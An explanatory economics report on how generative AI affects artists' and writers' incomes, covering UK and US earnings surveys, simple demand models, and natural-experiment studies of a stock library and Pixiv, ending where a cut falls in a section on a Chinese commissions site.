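# Artists' and writers' incomes under generative AI, and whether keeping work out of training helps

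## How artists and writers earn, and what generative AI sells against them

A generative AI model learns patterns from very many existing works and produces new text, images or sound. Companies offer such models free or for a monthly fee, and customers use them to make illustrations, articles, advertising copy and whole books, much of it similar to what artists and writers sell. Many of the works used to train these models also came from artists and writers. Leeson and Ryssdal (2024) noted in *The “poison pill” that protects artists’ work from AI scraping* that AI companies commonly copy art they find online and use it without paying. Many creators have responded by trying to keep their work away from those companies. Whether that protects their income depends partly on how they earn it.

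### Ways of earning

Few artists or writers live on one kind of income. The main kinds differ in what the buyer gets for the money.

| Kind of income | How it works | What the money buys |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | An employer pays a staff writer, designer or animator by the month | A person |
| Live work | A school, festival or college pays for a talk, class or workshop | A person |
| Commission | A client orders a piece and pays an agreed fee | A product made to order, plus some of a person's time and judgement |
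| Subscription | Fans pay monthly for one writer's newsletter, or a service such as Kindle Unlimited shares out its subscribers' fees among many authors | Largely a person in the first case, products in the second |
| Sale of an original | A collector buys a painting or print | A product, often one whose value depends on who made it |
| Royalty | A publisher pays the author a percentage on each copy sold | A finished product |
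| Stock licence | A customer pays a picture library to use an existing image, and the library passes on a share | A finished product |

A generative model can supply products, such as a picture of a handshake for a sales presentation, and a customer who would otherwise have used a stock library has little reason to care who made it. A model can't visit a school and talk to the pupils in person, which is what a school pays a visiting novelist to do. Commissions fall somewhere between. A client who orders a logo receives a file, but the fee also covers a designer who asks what the business does and revises the logo if the client's partner dislikes it.

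Royalties are less uniform than the table suggests. A reader who has waited two years for a novelist's next book pays for the name as well as the text, but one who wants any short guide to keeping chickens probably doesn't, so a seller can more easily offer that reader a machine-made one. *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports on a study that found thousands of self-published books on Amazon with at least half their content generated by AI.

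An author's contract sets how much of each sale they receive. *UK Authors' Earnings and Contracts 2022* (Thomas, Battisti and Kretschmer, 2022), a survey of British writers, found average royalty rates of about 11% on hardbacks, 15% on paperbacks and 24% on e-books. Some publishers pay an advance before publication. The literary agent Wood (2026), in *When can writers quit their day job?*, describes it as a loan that the author repays out of royalties, though publishers do not normally ask for the money back if the book sells badly. Among writers who spend at least half their working time writing, the share who had received an advance fell from 82% in 2006 to 60% in 2022. Some authors sign a buy-out, which transfers the whole copyright for a lump sum; 32% of all survey respondents had signed at least one. They can no longer license those works to anyone, including AI companies.

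Smaller sums come from collective licences, under which schools and businesses pay one body for the right to copy from many authors. In Britain that body is the Copyright Licensing Agency, and the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS) passes the writers' share on to its members. According to its *September 2026 distribution* (2026), ALCS paid 31,569 members that month, and 60.6% of them got between £10 and £100.

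### What creators typically earn

Surveys of creators usually report the median, the income of the person in the middle of the list, because a few very high earners pull the mean far above what most people make. In the 2018 survey of UK writers by CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, those who spent at least half their working time writing earned a mean of £21,495 from publishers and a median of £3,720. Publishers supplied about 70% of this group's average writing income, and lectures and self-publishing about 9% each, so most of the money came from products.

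The 2022 survey by Thomas and colleagues, also from CREATe, is still the main source on British authors' earnings. ALCS cited it as its most recent survey in *Our response to the Freelancer Champion appointments* (2026). The researchers invited about 60,000 writers, and 2,759 responded. Only 588 of those who spend at least half their time writing reported what they earned from it, and this group's median income from self-employed writing was £7,000 in the tax year 2020/21. The median for all respondents, most of whom write on the side, was £2,000.

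Most of these authors don't live on £7,000 alone. Their median income from all sources was about £21,500, and their median household income was £45,000. Only 19% earned all their income from writing, down from 40% in 2006. The highest-earning tenth of all respondents received 47% of the group's total income, which includes salaries from other jobs as well as earnings from writing.

In 2021 prices, the same group's median writing income fell by 60%, from £17,608 in the 2006 survey to £7,000 in the 2022 one. All of that fall came before ChatGPT's public release in November 2022. The pandemic explains some of the drop at the end (the median was £8,000 the year before), but little of the decline over the previous fifteen years. When the £7,000 figure is cited in a complaint about AI, it reflects how little authors already earned when the models arrived.

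American figures look similar. The Authors Guild (2023), the largest US writers' organisation, surveyed 5,699 published authors about their 2022 incomes. Full-time authors had a median of $10,000 from books and $20,000 once they added teaching, editing, speaking and other related work. For all authors, including part-timers, the medians were $2,000 and $5,000. Incomes varied widely by genre, with full-time romance writers earning a median of $31,725 from books and literary novelists $5,000.

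One group did well in the American survey, the full-time self-published authors who had started by 2018. Their median income was $24,000 in 2022, up from $13,700 four years earlier. Some of that rise may have occurred because authors who gave up in between were not counted in 2022. Incomes in self-publishing are at least as uneven as in the rest of the trade. In a non-random 2025 survey of 1,346 self-published authors by the marketing firm Written Word Media, 44% made $100 a month or less and 8% made more than $10,000, according to Breed's forum summary, *What the 2025 indie author income survey actually says*.

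The best British source on visual artists' earnings is CREATe's *New Report* (2024), based on a survey of 1,451 people. Those who spend most of their working time on art had a median self-employed income of £12,500, down 47.5% in real terms between 2010 and 2023. Women's median was £7,500 and disabled artists' was £3,750. Amy Thomas and Arthur Ehlinger, who led the research, said that AI had dominated recent worries about lost work, and that the pandemic and Brexit had harmed artists disproportionately.

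A smaller, more recent survey, *Understanding UK Artists' Livelihoods* (Jarvis, Barker and Henry, 2025), used an open call to ask 271 UK artists about their income in calendar year 2024. Selling their work earned 17% of them nothing, 56% between £1 and £4,999, and 13% more than £15,000. The share above £15,000 rose to 27% when the researchers added teaching, public commissions, curating and similar work, so many of the better-off artists passed that level only with income from work other than selling finished pieces. The report gives a median of £12,500 for this wider income, which can't be right because its own figures put 53% of respondents below £5,000.

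The pattern holds elsewhere. Over 1,000 Australian book authors surveyed in 2022 earned an average of A$18,200 from authorship and A$64,900 from all sources, researchers reported in The Conversation. Australian visual and craft artists averaged A$13,937 from their practice in 2023–24, according to RMIT's *Australia’s visual and craft arts sector likened to the gig economy*. These averages look like means, so the typical Australian creator probably earned less. CREATe put median earnings at £17,500 for UK freelance journalists who spend at least half their working time on journalism. In the United States, Novak and byers (2026), in *Freelance journalism rates have barely changed since 2000*, traced a stagnation in pay that began long before chatbots.

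### Telling AI's effect from everything else

Artquest's *Tracking changes in artists income levels and types between 2022 and 2024* reports that 20% fewer UK artists earned money regularly from their practice over those two years. Image generators spread during that period, but prices were also high and household budgets were squeezed, so the figure cannot separate these effects. Most serious studies of AI and creative income therefore use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group.

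In an invented case, a website sells drawings and sound effects. In March it starts to accept AI-made images, but no AI-made sounds. Before March the average illustrator on the site earned $100 a month and the average sound designer $80. By the following year both earn $70.

Someone who looked only at the illustrators would blame AI for the whole $30 drop. Someone who compared the two groups at the end would find them level and conclude that nothing had happened. But the sound designers lost $10 with no AI to compete with, perhaps because the whole site lost customers, and it's reasonable to suppose that illustrators would have lost about $10 for the same reason. The estimate is what remains:

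(70 − 100) − (70 − 80) = −20

AI images cost the average illustrator $20 a month.

The result depends on the assumption that the two groups would have moved in step without the AI images. Researchers cannot observe this, so they check whether the groups moved together in the months before the event. They also have to choose whether to compare changes in dollars or in percentages, which can change the result. Here the illustrators lost 30% and the sound designers 12.5%.

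A second weakness is that the groups can affect each other. If illustrators who can no longer sell drawings take up sound effects, they push down sound designers' income too, and the subtraction understates AI's harm. The $20 also excludes illustrators who left the site, unless the researchers count their income as zero.

### How a model learns from scraped work

Scraping is the automatic copying of material from websites by a program called a crawler. To build a model, a company scrapes a very large collection of material, often adds books and licensed archives, and then trains the model on all of it.

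Training a text model means, roughly, that software gives it the start of a passage from the collection and has it calculate how likely each possible next word is. The software then adjusts the model's internal settings, which are billions of numbers, so that the real next word would have come out slightly more likely. It repeats this over trillions of words. For images, a common method adds random speckle to a captioned picture and adjusts the settings until the model can identify which part is speckle. When a customer later types a description, the model starts from pure speckle and removes it step by step, guided by the words, to produce a picture.

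Training leaves the company with a set of numerical settings rather than a stored collection of pictures. Models can still sometimes reproduce a passage or image, especially one that appeared many times in the training collection. Each work slightly changed settings that millions of other works also changed, so a company can't easily remove one artist's influence from a finished model.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small, chosen set of works, such as one author's books. The model can already write a grammatical paragraph and end a chapter, so the new material only has to teach it a particular voice. Ten novels, or about a million words, may make up an entire fine-tuning set, but they would be only one part in ten million of a ten-trillion-word collection used for ordinary training.

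Fetching a page to answer a question is different from training on it. When a user asks a chatbot about this morning's council meeting, the chatbot's software sends a crawler to a local newspaper's site and places the text of the article beside the question for the model to work from. The model's settings do not change, so after the conversation it holds no more of the article than it did before. The newspaper may still have lost a reader, since the user got the news without visiting the site. This can happen even to a reporter whose articles have never been in a training collection. Blocking every crawler today, even if their operators comply, does nothing about models that were trained on the site last year.

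### Lost income and withheld work

Withholding means any attempt to keep one's work out of training. A creator might block crawlers, opt out through a form or register, refuse a licence, or post less. Some artists also cloak their images, making small changes that are hard for people to see but are meant to mislead a model that trains on them.

Artists can lose income to generative AI even if no model has trained on their work. Suppose an illustrator sells birthday-party drawings through a stock library, and none of them has been used in training. If the library's customers switch to an image generator for party drawings, the illustrator loses those customers just as a rival whose entire portfolio was used would, because the generator learned to draw balloons from other people's work. People often argue that artists should keep their work out of models because the models cost them money,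 but that loss alone doesn't show that withholding work would help.

To test whether AI competition lowers an illustrator's income, researchers would compare the illustrator's earnings with an image generator on sale and without it. To test whether withholding work from training helps, they would keep the generator on sale and compare earnings when it was trained on the illustrator's drawings and when it wasn't. Most studies with good income data make the first comparison, which can show a large loss without showing whether withholding helps.

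Withholding could still help if the generator were noticeably worse at party drawings without this illustrator's work, which is more plausible when someone wants to imitate that one style than when customers want any balloon. A great many illustrators withholding at once might also have an effect that none of them could have alone. In the interview with Leeson and Ryssdal, Ben Zhao, the University of Chicago computer scientist who leads the project behind two tools for altering images, described a different aim, which is to make training on scraped images so expensive that companies start to think about paying artists for licences. That would bring artists some money, but the generator would stay on the market, and a model trained on licensed drawings also competes with illustrators.

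## How cheap machine-made work changes a creator's income

An illustrator's income from selling pictures is the payment for each sale times the number of sales, less what the pictures cost to make. If a stock library pays $2 per download and customers download a picture 50 times, that picture earns $100 before costs. A generative model can change the number of sales, the payment and the costs. Customers may take a generated picture instead, the library may pay less per download, or the illustrator may use the model to work faster.

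Whether creators make fewer sales or earn less per job depends on who sets the price. Stock libraries commonly charge the same price for every image, as did the one Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, so extra competition there mostly affects how often each picture sells. A freelance illustrator can cut the fee to keep a client, and a count of jobs would then miss the lost income.

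### Effects on sales

Substitution happens when a customer uses a machine-made drawing instead of buying one from a person. Market expansion happens when total sales rise because the product became cheaper, better or more varied. For example, a village newsletter editor who never paid for pictures might now buy a few. Both usually happen at once, so a rise in total sales doesn't show whether human creators gained or lost.

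The number of good books can rise even if average quality falls. *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) illustrates this by comparing 200,000 books with a million whose average quality is half a standard deviation (a measure of spread) lower. In this example, the number of books at least two standard deviations above the old average rises from about 4,550 to about 6,210. Readers have more good books to choose from, but an author who writes at that level has over a third more rivals.

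Market dilution happens when the number of works grows faster than buyers' spending, so income per work falls. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that cheap books of low average quality can still take sales if there are enough of them. On a subscription service, authors can earn less per loan even if readers borrow as many human-written books as before. Suppose a service shares $1 million among a million loans of human-written books, or $1 each. If subscribers also borrow 250,000 AI-written books and the pool stays the same size, each loan pays 80 cents.

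Crowding out is a fall in human-made output or sales caused by machine-made work entering the same market. Some creators stop producing, while others move to subjects with less AI competition. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, found that illustrators on the art site Pixiv who were more exposed to AI drew a wider range of characters and series. Such moves can increase competition in parts of the market that have few AI images.

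### How rival works divide the buyers

Economists often estimate how buyers choose among many similar products with a formula called the logit. When N works are on sale, the share of potential buyers who choose work j is

share of j = exp(d_j) / (1 + exp(d_1) + exp(d_2) + … + exp(d_N))

Here d is a work's average appeal to buyers after accounting for its price, and exp(d) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power d. Taking the exponential turns any appeal, even a negative one, into a positive weight. The sum covers every work on sale, including j. Individual tastes vary around the average, so buyers don't all choose the work with the highest average appeal.

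The 1 represents the outside option, which Caltech's *Discrete-Choice Models of Demand* describes as buying "nothing at all". Economists set its appeal to zero, and exp(0) is 1 (Levin, 2009, *Demand Estimation*). The outside option can also include alternatives to buying on the platform. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) counts general-purpose AI as part of it in a model of a creative platform. A customer who makes a picture with a chatbot has left the library's market, and the library's own figures would show only a lost sale.

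Suppose 1,000 people visit a picture library, and each buys one picture or none. Ten human illustrators each have one picture on sale, and each picture has a weight of 0.1 (an appeal of about −2.3). The denominator is 1 + 10 × 0.1 = 2, so each picture sells to 0.1/2, or 5%, of the visitors. At $2 a sale, each illustrator earns $100.

Twenty AI pictures then enter the market. Each has a weight of 0.05, half that of a human picture, because buyers like them less. This raises the denominator from 2 to 3, so each human picture's share falls from 5% to 3.3%.

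| | Before AI | AI pictures arrive | AI pictures arrive and buyers value human work more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of each human picture | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Weight of each AI picture | none on sale | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Denominator | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Total sales | 500 | 667 | 800 |
| Sales of human pictures | 500 | 333 | 600 |
| Income per illustrator | $100 | $67 | $120 |

The AI pictures sell 333 copies, half to people who would otherwise have bought nothing and half to people who would have bought from an illustrator. As a result, total sales rise by a third, but the illustrators' income falls by a third.

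The last column changes one assumption. Buyers who see AI pictures everywhere come to value human ones more, so the weight of a human picture rises from 0.1 to 0.3. The illustrators now earn more than before AI arrived. In Fortune (2026), Zhang, a researcher who has measured the recent surge in new smartphone apps, predicted that consumers will turn towards the things in which "humans will matter more", which would be a change of this kind. In the middle column, buyers already preferred each human picture to each AI one, but the illustrators still lost a third of their income. The weight of human work would have to double to bring them back to $100.

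The plain logit probably overstates the illustrators' income in the middle column, because it assumes that AI pictures draw buyers from human pictures and from the people who buy nothing in proportion to their numbers. In practice, someone who already buys pictures is more likely to buy an AI one than someone who never does. Reimers and Waldfogel therefore use a nested logit for books, which adds a number σ between 0 and 1 that is higher when a new book takes more of its readers from other books. With their main value of 0.443, and weights that again double when the AI pictures arrive, total sales rise to only about 595 and each illustrator earns about $60.

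Both versions also assume that more choice never harms buyers, but it can when the options are tedious to sort through. *Demand Estimation with Variable Choice Sets* (2026) found that, for American health insurance, ignoring this effect overstated the benefit of extra plans by 43%.

### Congestion and crowding out in Goldberg and Lam's model

In the logit example, ten human pictures stay on sale however little they earn, and every buyer compares all the pictures without effort. In Goldberg and Lam's model, creators can leave the market and buyers have to search.

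Each potential creator can make one image by hand, make one with AI, or stay out. The people with the lowest costs by hand have the highest costs with AI, so the two methods attract different people. The price is fixed. Buyers are more likely to visit the library when it has more images and when those images are more likely to please them. Each visitor sees one randomly chosen image and buys it if it is good enough.

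Goldberg and Lam's simulation has 5,000 potential creators and 4,500 potential buyers. The cost of making an image by hand is spread evenly from 1 to 5, which can be read as dollars. A visitor finds 25% of hand-made images worth buying. The percentage of potential buyers who visit is that same 25% plus the percentage of potential creators who take part. The following example adds an invented price of $8, all of which goes to the creator.

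Without AI, 2,250 creators take part, or 45% of them. They attract 25% + 45% = 70% of potential buyers, which is 3,150 visitors for 2,250 images, or 1.4 visitors per image. A quarter of visits end in a sale, so the average image sells 0.35 times and earns $2.80. That just covers the costs of the creator with the 2,250th-lowest costs, so no creator has a reason to enter or leave.

Now AI becomes cheap enough that 2,000 newcomers enter, and visitors like their images as often as the existing ones. All 4,500 buyers visit because the library has more to offer. But there are only 1.2 visitors per image, so the average image sells 0.30 times and earns $2.40. This fall in sales per image is called congestion. Creators who work by hand at a cost above $2.40 now lose money, and 500 of them leave, which is called crowding out. Total sales rise from about 790 to 1,125, but sales of hand-made images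 fall by a third to 525.

The match rate, the share of visits that end in a sale, stayed at one in four because the AI images were as good as the others. If visitors bought only one AI image in eight, people would expect more wasted visits and some would stay away. Once creators had adjusted, the library would sell about 720 images, fewer than before AI, and hand-made sales would fall to about 440. Bad AI images can therefore hurt illustrators more than passable ones, because they drive customers away from the whole library.

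Very good AI images can instead help the illustrators who remain. They attract extra buyers, and since visitors pick at random, some of those buyers come across hand-made images. With these numbers, a hand-made image sells more often than before only if visitors like AI images more than twice as often as human ones, and Goldberg and Lam expect a market with AI images that good to move towards having no human creators. The benefit also depends on visitors picking at random, because a library that ranked its best-selling AI images first would send few of the extra visitors to hand-made ones.

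The model also assumes that each creator makes one image, but a person with a generator can upload hundreds, so real congestion could be worse. Goldberg and Lam's measurements place the library they studied between the extremes. Its AI images were somewhat better than the rest, total sales were higher, and each image was less likely to sell.

### When creators use AI themselves

Creators can also use AI to cut their own costs. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) models work made by hand as costing c and work made with AI as costing δc, where δ is between 0 and 1. The AI version may be of lower or higher quality than the handmade version.

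Suppose an illustrator charges $100 for a picture that takes $60 worth of time, and so clears $40. If AI halves the time, the illustrator clears $70. But rivals can save the same time, and if competition pushes the fee down to $65, the illustrator clears $35, less than the original $40. At that fee, an illustrator who refuses to use AI clears $5. A tool that everyone can use raises a creator's income only if fees and sales fall by less than costs do. It also lets people who couldn't have made the work before compete for it.

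*Flattening Supply Chains* (2025) models a market in which both a creator and the creator's customers can make content with AI. In this market, AI makes the creator's work cheaper but also lets customers do without the creator.

### Why the effect differs between kinds of work

In the plain logit, AI works reduce the sales of every human work in a market by the same percentage. That percentage is the AI works' total weight divided by the new denominator, or 1/3 in the illustrators' case. Losses therefore differ between kinds of work mainly because of what else their buyers would accept.

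Buyers who need a stock picture of a handshake would accept almost any competent one. AI pictures add a lot to what was already on sale, the library fixes the price, and the extra customers mostly buy the new pictures. A stock illustrator's loss should therefore be about as large as the one in the worked example, or larger.

Genre novels, such as detective stories and romances, have more protection from machine-made competition. Their readers often read many books, so an AI-written romance may add to someone's reading instead of replacing a human-written one. Some readers follow particular authors, but many come back for familiar plots, which a model can supply in quantity. And when a subscriber borrows both books, the human author may still receive less for each loan.

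A commissioned portrait is made for one client, so other portraits do little to dilute the painter's income. The danger is substitution, where the client uses a generator instead and the painter loses the whole fee. In the model by Luo and colleagues, a customer weighs how far a ready-made work differs from what they want against the effort of prompting a generator until the result fits. A client who wants a funny picture of the dog for a birthday card may well do the prompting, but a generator can't supply an oil painting of a grandmother for the dining room.

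A known author's next book is in the strongest position. Suppose the author's fans give it a weight of 9, against 1 for buying nothing, so 90% of them buy it. AI novels with a total weight of 1, the same as the AI pictures, would cut that to 9/11, or 82%. The author would lose about a tenth of those sales, compared with the third that the illustrators lost. In *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) reach a similar split in theory, with AI taking the cheap end of a market and people keeping a premium niche. The median author in the British earnings survey made £7,000 from writing, so probably few of those surveyed have enough devoted readers to belong to that niche.

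### Competition from a model that never saw the work

Neither the logit nor Goldberg and Lam's model has a term for whose pictures a generator was trained on. Every effect described above, not only substitution, can therefore affect the illustrator whose party drawings no model had trained on. Adobe (2024) stated that Firefly, its image generator, does not train on everything contributors submit to its stock library, so some of those contributors are in the same position.

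We can also use the logit to estimate what one illustrator would gain by withholding drawings from training. Suppose the generator in the worked example trained on one illustrator's drawings, and leaving them out would lower the total weight of the AI pictures from 1 to 0.999. The illustrator would then sell 33.34 copies instead of 33.33. Among customers who want that illustrator's style, leaving the drawings out could remove most of the AI weight, and sales to them would rise back towards 50.

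## Stock images and online illustration

Researchers have used two natural experiments to measure what happens to human artists when AI images enter their market. In a natural experiment, an event the researchers didn't arrange affects one group but not a similar one, and a method called difference-in-differences compares how the two groups change. Goldberg and Lam studied a large stock library that began to accept AI images. Kim and colleagues studied Pixiv, a Japanese site for drawings in the style of comics and animation, after a company launched a generator for that style.

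### A stock library opens to AI images

The library offers nearly half a billion images and videos. Its customers, such as businesses and journalists, pay a monthly fee for a set number of images, and the artist receives 33% of the net price of each one. On a $30 plan with ten images, the artist earns about $1 an image.

In December 2022 the library announced that it would accept AI images if sellers labelled them. Mainly because of copyright worries, it kept them out of its "editorial" section, which holds news pictures and pictures of real brands. A seller could upload an AI image of a tennis ball, for example, but not one of a Starbucks. Goldberg and Lam treated each search keyword as a small market and collected 3.3 million images by 62,000 artists. They compared 395 brand-name keywords with about 1,450 ordinary ones, where AI images could compete. Before the announcement, uploads, artist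 numbers and sales had followed roughly the same trends in both groups.

Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, gives newer estimates from the same library. The table sets them beside the 2025 ones.

| Change in ordinary keywords, relative to brand names | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Images uploaded | +119% | +136% |
| Non-AI images uploaded | −20% | −15% |
| Active artists | +89% | +47% |
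| Active non-AI artists | −22% | −29% |
| Images sold | +48% | +82% |
| Non-AI images sold | −32% | −28% |

Press accounts of the 2025 version give smaller increases. *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (Waikar, 2025) reports 78% more images and 39% more sales. Those figures are changes in logarithms, equivalent to the 119% and 48% in the table.

On the 2026 estimates, a keyword that would have sold 100 images without AI sold about 182, of which 72 were non-AI and 110 AI-made. Human artists therefore lost about 28% of their sales, but only about a quarter of the AI images' sales replaced sales of human work, and the rest were additional. In the worked example with ten illustrators, half of the AI images' sales replaced human ones, so the library's customers were less inclined to substitute one kind of picture for the other than that example assumed.

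The estimated loss for human artists depends less on assumptions about when images sell than the estimated rise in total sales does. Goldberg and Lam could see whether an image had ever sold, but not when or how often, and 73% had never sold. Their main estimates assume that an image sells in its first month or not at all. When they instead spread sales over later months, using delays observed in a smaller sample, the estimated rise in total sales shrank from 48% to 13%, while the estimated fall in non-AI sales changed only slightly, from 32% to 34%.

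The library's decision may not have caused all of that fall. Over the same months, customers could increasingly make their own picture of a tennis ball with a generator such as Midjourney, but they could not so easily make a usable picture of a real shop. Sales of ordinary images might therefore have dropped relative to brand images even if the library had kept its ban. Goldberg and Lam think few customers left for this reason, because customers pay the library for reliable sourcing and clear rights.

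Artists may also have moved from ordinary pictures to brand pictures, which would make the fall in uploads look too large. Goldberg and Lam checked this by giving more weight to brand keywords whose images looked least like those in each ordinary keyword. The estimated fall then shrank from 20% to 13% for non-AI uploads and from 22% to 17% for non-AI artists. These smaller estimates are consistent with some artists having moved, but the effect is still substantial.

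### Whether human artists left or switched to AI

A "non-AI artist" in these figures is anyone who uploaded at least one image made without AI to a keyword in a given month. An artist who uploaded 50 AI images and one photograph still counts. Artists drop out of the count if they switch entirely to AI, close their account, take a break or upload to a different keyword instead, so the 29% fall does not measure how many people gave up selling pictures.

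The timing suggests that many did stop uploading, at least for a while. The library's new policy took effect about six months after it was announced. According to the 2025 version, the number of non-AI artists had already fallen by 16% during those months, and the total number of artists by 14%. If most of the missing artists had switched to AI, the total would have fallen less. Sellers were angry about the announcement, and one wrote on a forum that an AI user "can just generate hundred images no problem". Lost sales to AI images can't have caused these early departures, because those images had barely arrived.

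Evidence from outside the library also suggests that few artists switch to generative AI. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026), a survey of 378 verified professionals, found that most strongly opposed using it. On Pixiv, fewer than 0.5% of established artists switched to posting mainly AI images. Stock contributors may be more willing to switch, since their customers rarely care who made a picture.

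Goldberg told Waikar that the artists who left "were probably lower-quality artists". He and Lam had trained a program on earlier sales to predict whether an image would sell, and the predicted appeal of non-AI images rose by about 2% after the change. However, sales of non-AI images also became concentrated among fewer sellers, so they concluded that some of those who left had held a sizeable share of their markets.

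The artists who stayed probably lost sales too. Non-AI sales and the number of non-AI artists fell by almost the same percentage, so average sales per remaining artist hardly changed. If the artists who left were the weaker sellers, that average should have risen unless those who stayed were typically selling less than before.

### Pixiv after the NovelAI launch

On 3 October 2022 the American company Anlatan added an image generator to NovelAI, its AI writing service, for as little as $10 a month. It was much better at anime drawings than earlier generators. By November, AI images made up about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv but only 4% of new comics. NovelAI could draw a convincing guitarist, but given the same prompt again, it changed the guitar's strap and the buttons on the shirt. Such changes hardly matter in a single picture, but they spoil a comic because its characters need to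 look the same from panel to panel.

Kim and colleagues therefore used comic artists as the comparison group. They followed 674,668 illustrators and 59,887 comic artists who had posted before the launch, and counted their monthly uploads until March 2023. Illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1% relative to those of comic artists, with a margin of error from about 5% to 15%. The relative fall was 11.3% for images made without AI.

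Changes in uploads varied widely around the average. The most productive 1% of illustrators, who had posted more than 12 images a month, cut their uploads by about 15%. The less productive half, who had posted about once a month or less, increased theirs by about 7%, possibly because some used AI for sketches or finishing touches. Studies of prominent artists on sites such as DeviantArt and Unsplash found larger cuts, which were partly a reaction to the use of the artists' work in training.

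Illustrators who earned money through the site seem at first to have been affected more. Kim and colleagues classed artists as commercial if at least half their earlier posts linked to somewhere fans could pay them, such as Patreon or a bookshop. Commercial illustrators' uploads fell by 14.3% relative to those of commercial comic artists, compared with 9.4% for other illustrators.

Much of that extra fall comes from the comparison group. Commercial comic artists increased their uploads by about 12% relative to other comic artists, while commercial illustrators posted about 6% more relative to other illustrators. The 14.3% therefore measures how far commercial illustrators fell behind commercial comic artists, who may have had their own reasons to post more, such as the return of large comic fairs after the pandemic. It doesn't show that commercial illustrators cut back more than hobbyists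 did.

### Fewer bookmarks

Pixiv records when users bookmark an image, so Kim and colleagues could measure the attention each image received every month, including images posted years earlier. After the launch, bookmarks per illustration fell by 28.5% to 32.4% relative to comics, depending on how they adjusted for the age of posts. The two groups had already diverged in the two months before the launch, so this estimate is less secure than the one for uploads. Kim and colleagues attribute the August gap to that month's Comic Market, a huge fair for self-published work and the first held in summer since the pandemic.

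AI images competed for attention through both quality and volume. Each received about 63 bookmarks a month in its first three months online, compared with 75 for other illustrations. Illustrators who joined after the launch and posted mainly AI images uploaded an average of 15.3 works a month, about ten times as many as the established illustrators.

The losses were larger where AI images were more concentrated. Most drawings on Pixiv show characters from an existing game, comic or animation, so Kim and colleagues grouped artists and posts by franchise. For each one, they divided the monthly number of AI illustrations after the launch by the monthly number of all illustrations before it. The ratio was around 0.6 for the most affected franchises and close to zero for others, such as *Detective Conan*.

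Their results imply that in a franchise with a ratio of 0.5, bookmarks per illustration fell about 45% further than in one with no AI images. Uploads fell only about 7% further, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance.

Kim and colleagues suggest several reasons why AI users favoured some franchises, including the amount of training material available and how strictly the owner enforces copyright. If training material matters, a franchise with few pictures in the training data might have attracted fewer AI images. An illustrator who draws *Genshin Impact* characters has little influence over how many pictures of them the data contains, because many thousands of other people draw them too.

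### Moving to other subjects

Some illustrators responded by changing what they drew. Kim and colleagues compared the 15% of illustrators most exposed to AI with the rest. The most exposed had relied heavily on descriptive tags that AI users also favoured. The most affected tenth of tags made up about 20% of those they used, and that share fell by about two percentage points after the launch. Illustrators whose franchises had attracted many AI images also diversified, adding an average of 0.06 franchises a month.

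These changes are small, and some might have happened anyway. Kim and colleagues identified the most exposed artists by what they had drawn before the launch, and people who happen to be drawing a lot of one thing tend to drift back towards the average. Consistent with this, illustrators who had used few of the affected tags began to use more of them.

In the newest estimates for the stock library, AI images clustered in a limited range of looks while human artists moved into niches. Results for smaller keywords in the 2025 version suggest how those artists might fare. Non-AI sales fell by 23% in keywords with fewer than 374 images, compared with 38% in larger ones. But uploads grew more in the smaller keywords, and each new non-AI image's chance of selling fell by about seven percentage points there, compared with four in the larger ones. An artist who moves to a quieter subject may escape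 some of the competition, but AI users can easily follow.

The library requires a signed release from anyone recognisable in an image, which is a problem for sellers of AI-generated pictures of people. This rule seems to have helped keep artists uploading, but not to have protected their sales. Non-AI uploads fell by about 17% in keywords made up mainly of pictures of people and by 23% elsewhere, while sales of non-AI images fell by nearly a third in both groups.

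### Whether comics are still a fair comparison

Newer image models can keep a character recognisable from one picture to the next, and AI comics are much easier to make than they were in 2022. This doesn't invalidate the Pixiv result, because its data end in March 2023, when image generators still struggled with comics. If anything, the few AI comics from that period would make the estimates too small, since comic artists would also have lost some readers to them.

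A repeat of the study with 2026 data would be much harder to interpret. If AI harmed comic artists and illustrators equally, difference-in-differences would show no effect, however much both had lost. Unseen Japan's *20% of Japan's Manga Artists and Illustrators* suggests that the harm has spread, describing manga artists as well as illustrators losing income to AI, though the survey figures it cites combine them with other freelancers. The stock library's comparison group should stay useful for longer, because it depends on a rule against AI images and not on AI being bad at a type of work.

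### From attention to income

Neither study observed what artists earned. The stock library study's measure is fairly close to income because every sale pays about the same. Its main omissions are repeat sales of popular images and whatever artists earned from other libraries. The Pixiv study's measure is further from income because anyone can view the drawings for free. Artists there earn money from monthly subscriptions to extra work, paid requests and books, and they use free drawings to attract potential buyers.

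Losing attention could reduce an artist's income. In an invented example, an illustrator earns $1,000 a month from 200 subscribers who each pay $5. Each month 10% of them cancel, and 20 new fans join after finding the free drawings. If bookmarks fall by 30% and new subscriptions fall in proportion, only 14 people join each month. After six months the illustrator has about 172 subscribers and earns $860 a month. The number eventually settles at 140, which brings in $700 a month.

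So a six-month study like the Pixiv one could miss more than half of the eventual loss, though that proportion is a guess. People who pay for an artist's work are probably keener than the average person who bookmarks a picture, and may be less easily distracted by AI images.

Uploads are a weaker guide to income. An illustrator who posts less may have given up, but may also have put more drawings behind a paywall or taken on more commissions. Most Pixiv artists posted once or twice a month and didn't link to anything for sale, so they lose little or no money when they upload less.

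*The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) studied the same NovelAI launch and came closer to measuring revenue. Hackers leaked the generator on 6 October 2022, three days after its release, and people in China, who previously had little access to image generators, began to use it for free. The study used data from Mihuashi, a Chinese site where customers post an order with a budget and choose an artist to fill it. It compared orders for full-length character drawings, which NovelAI was good at, with orders for wallpapers.

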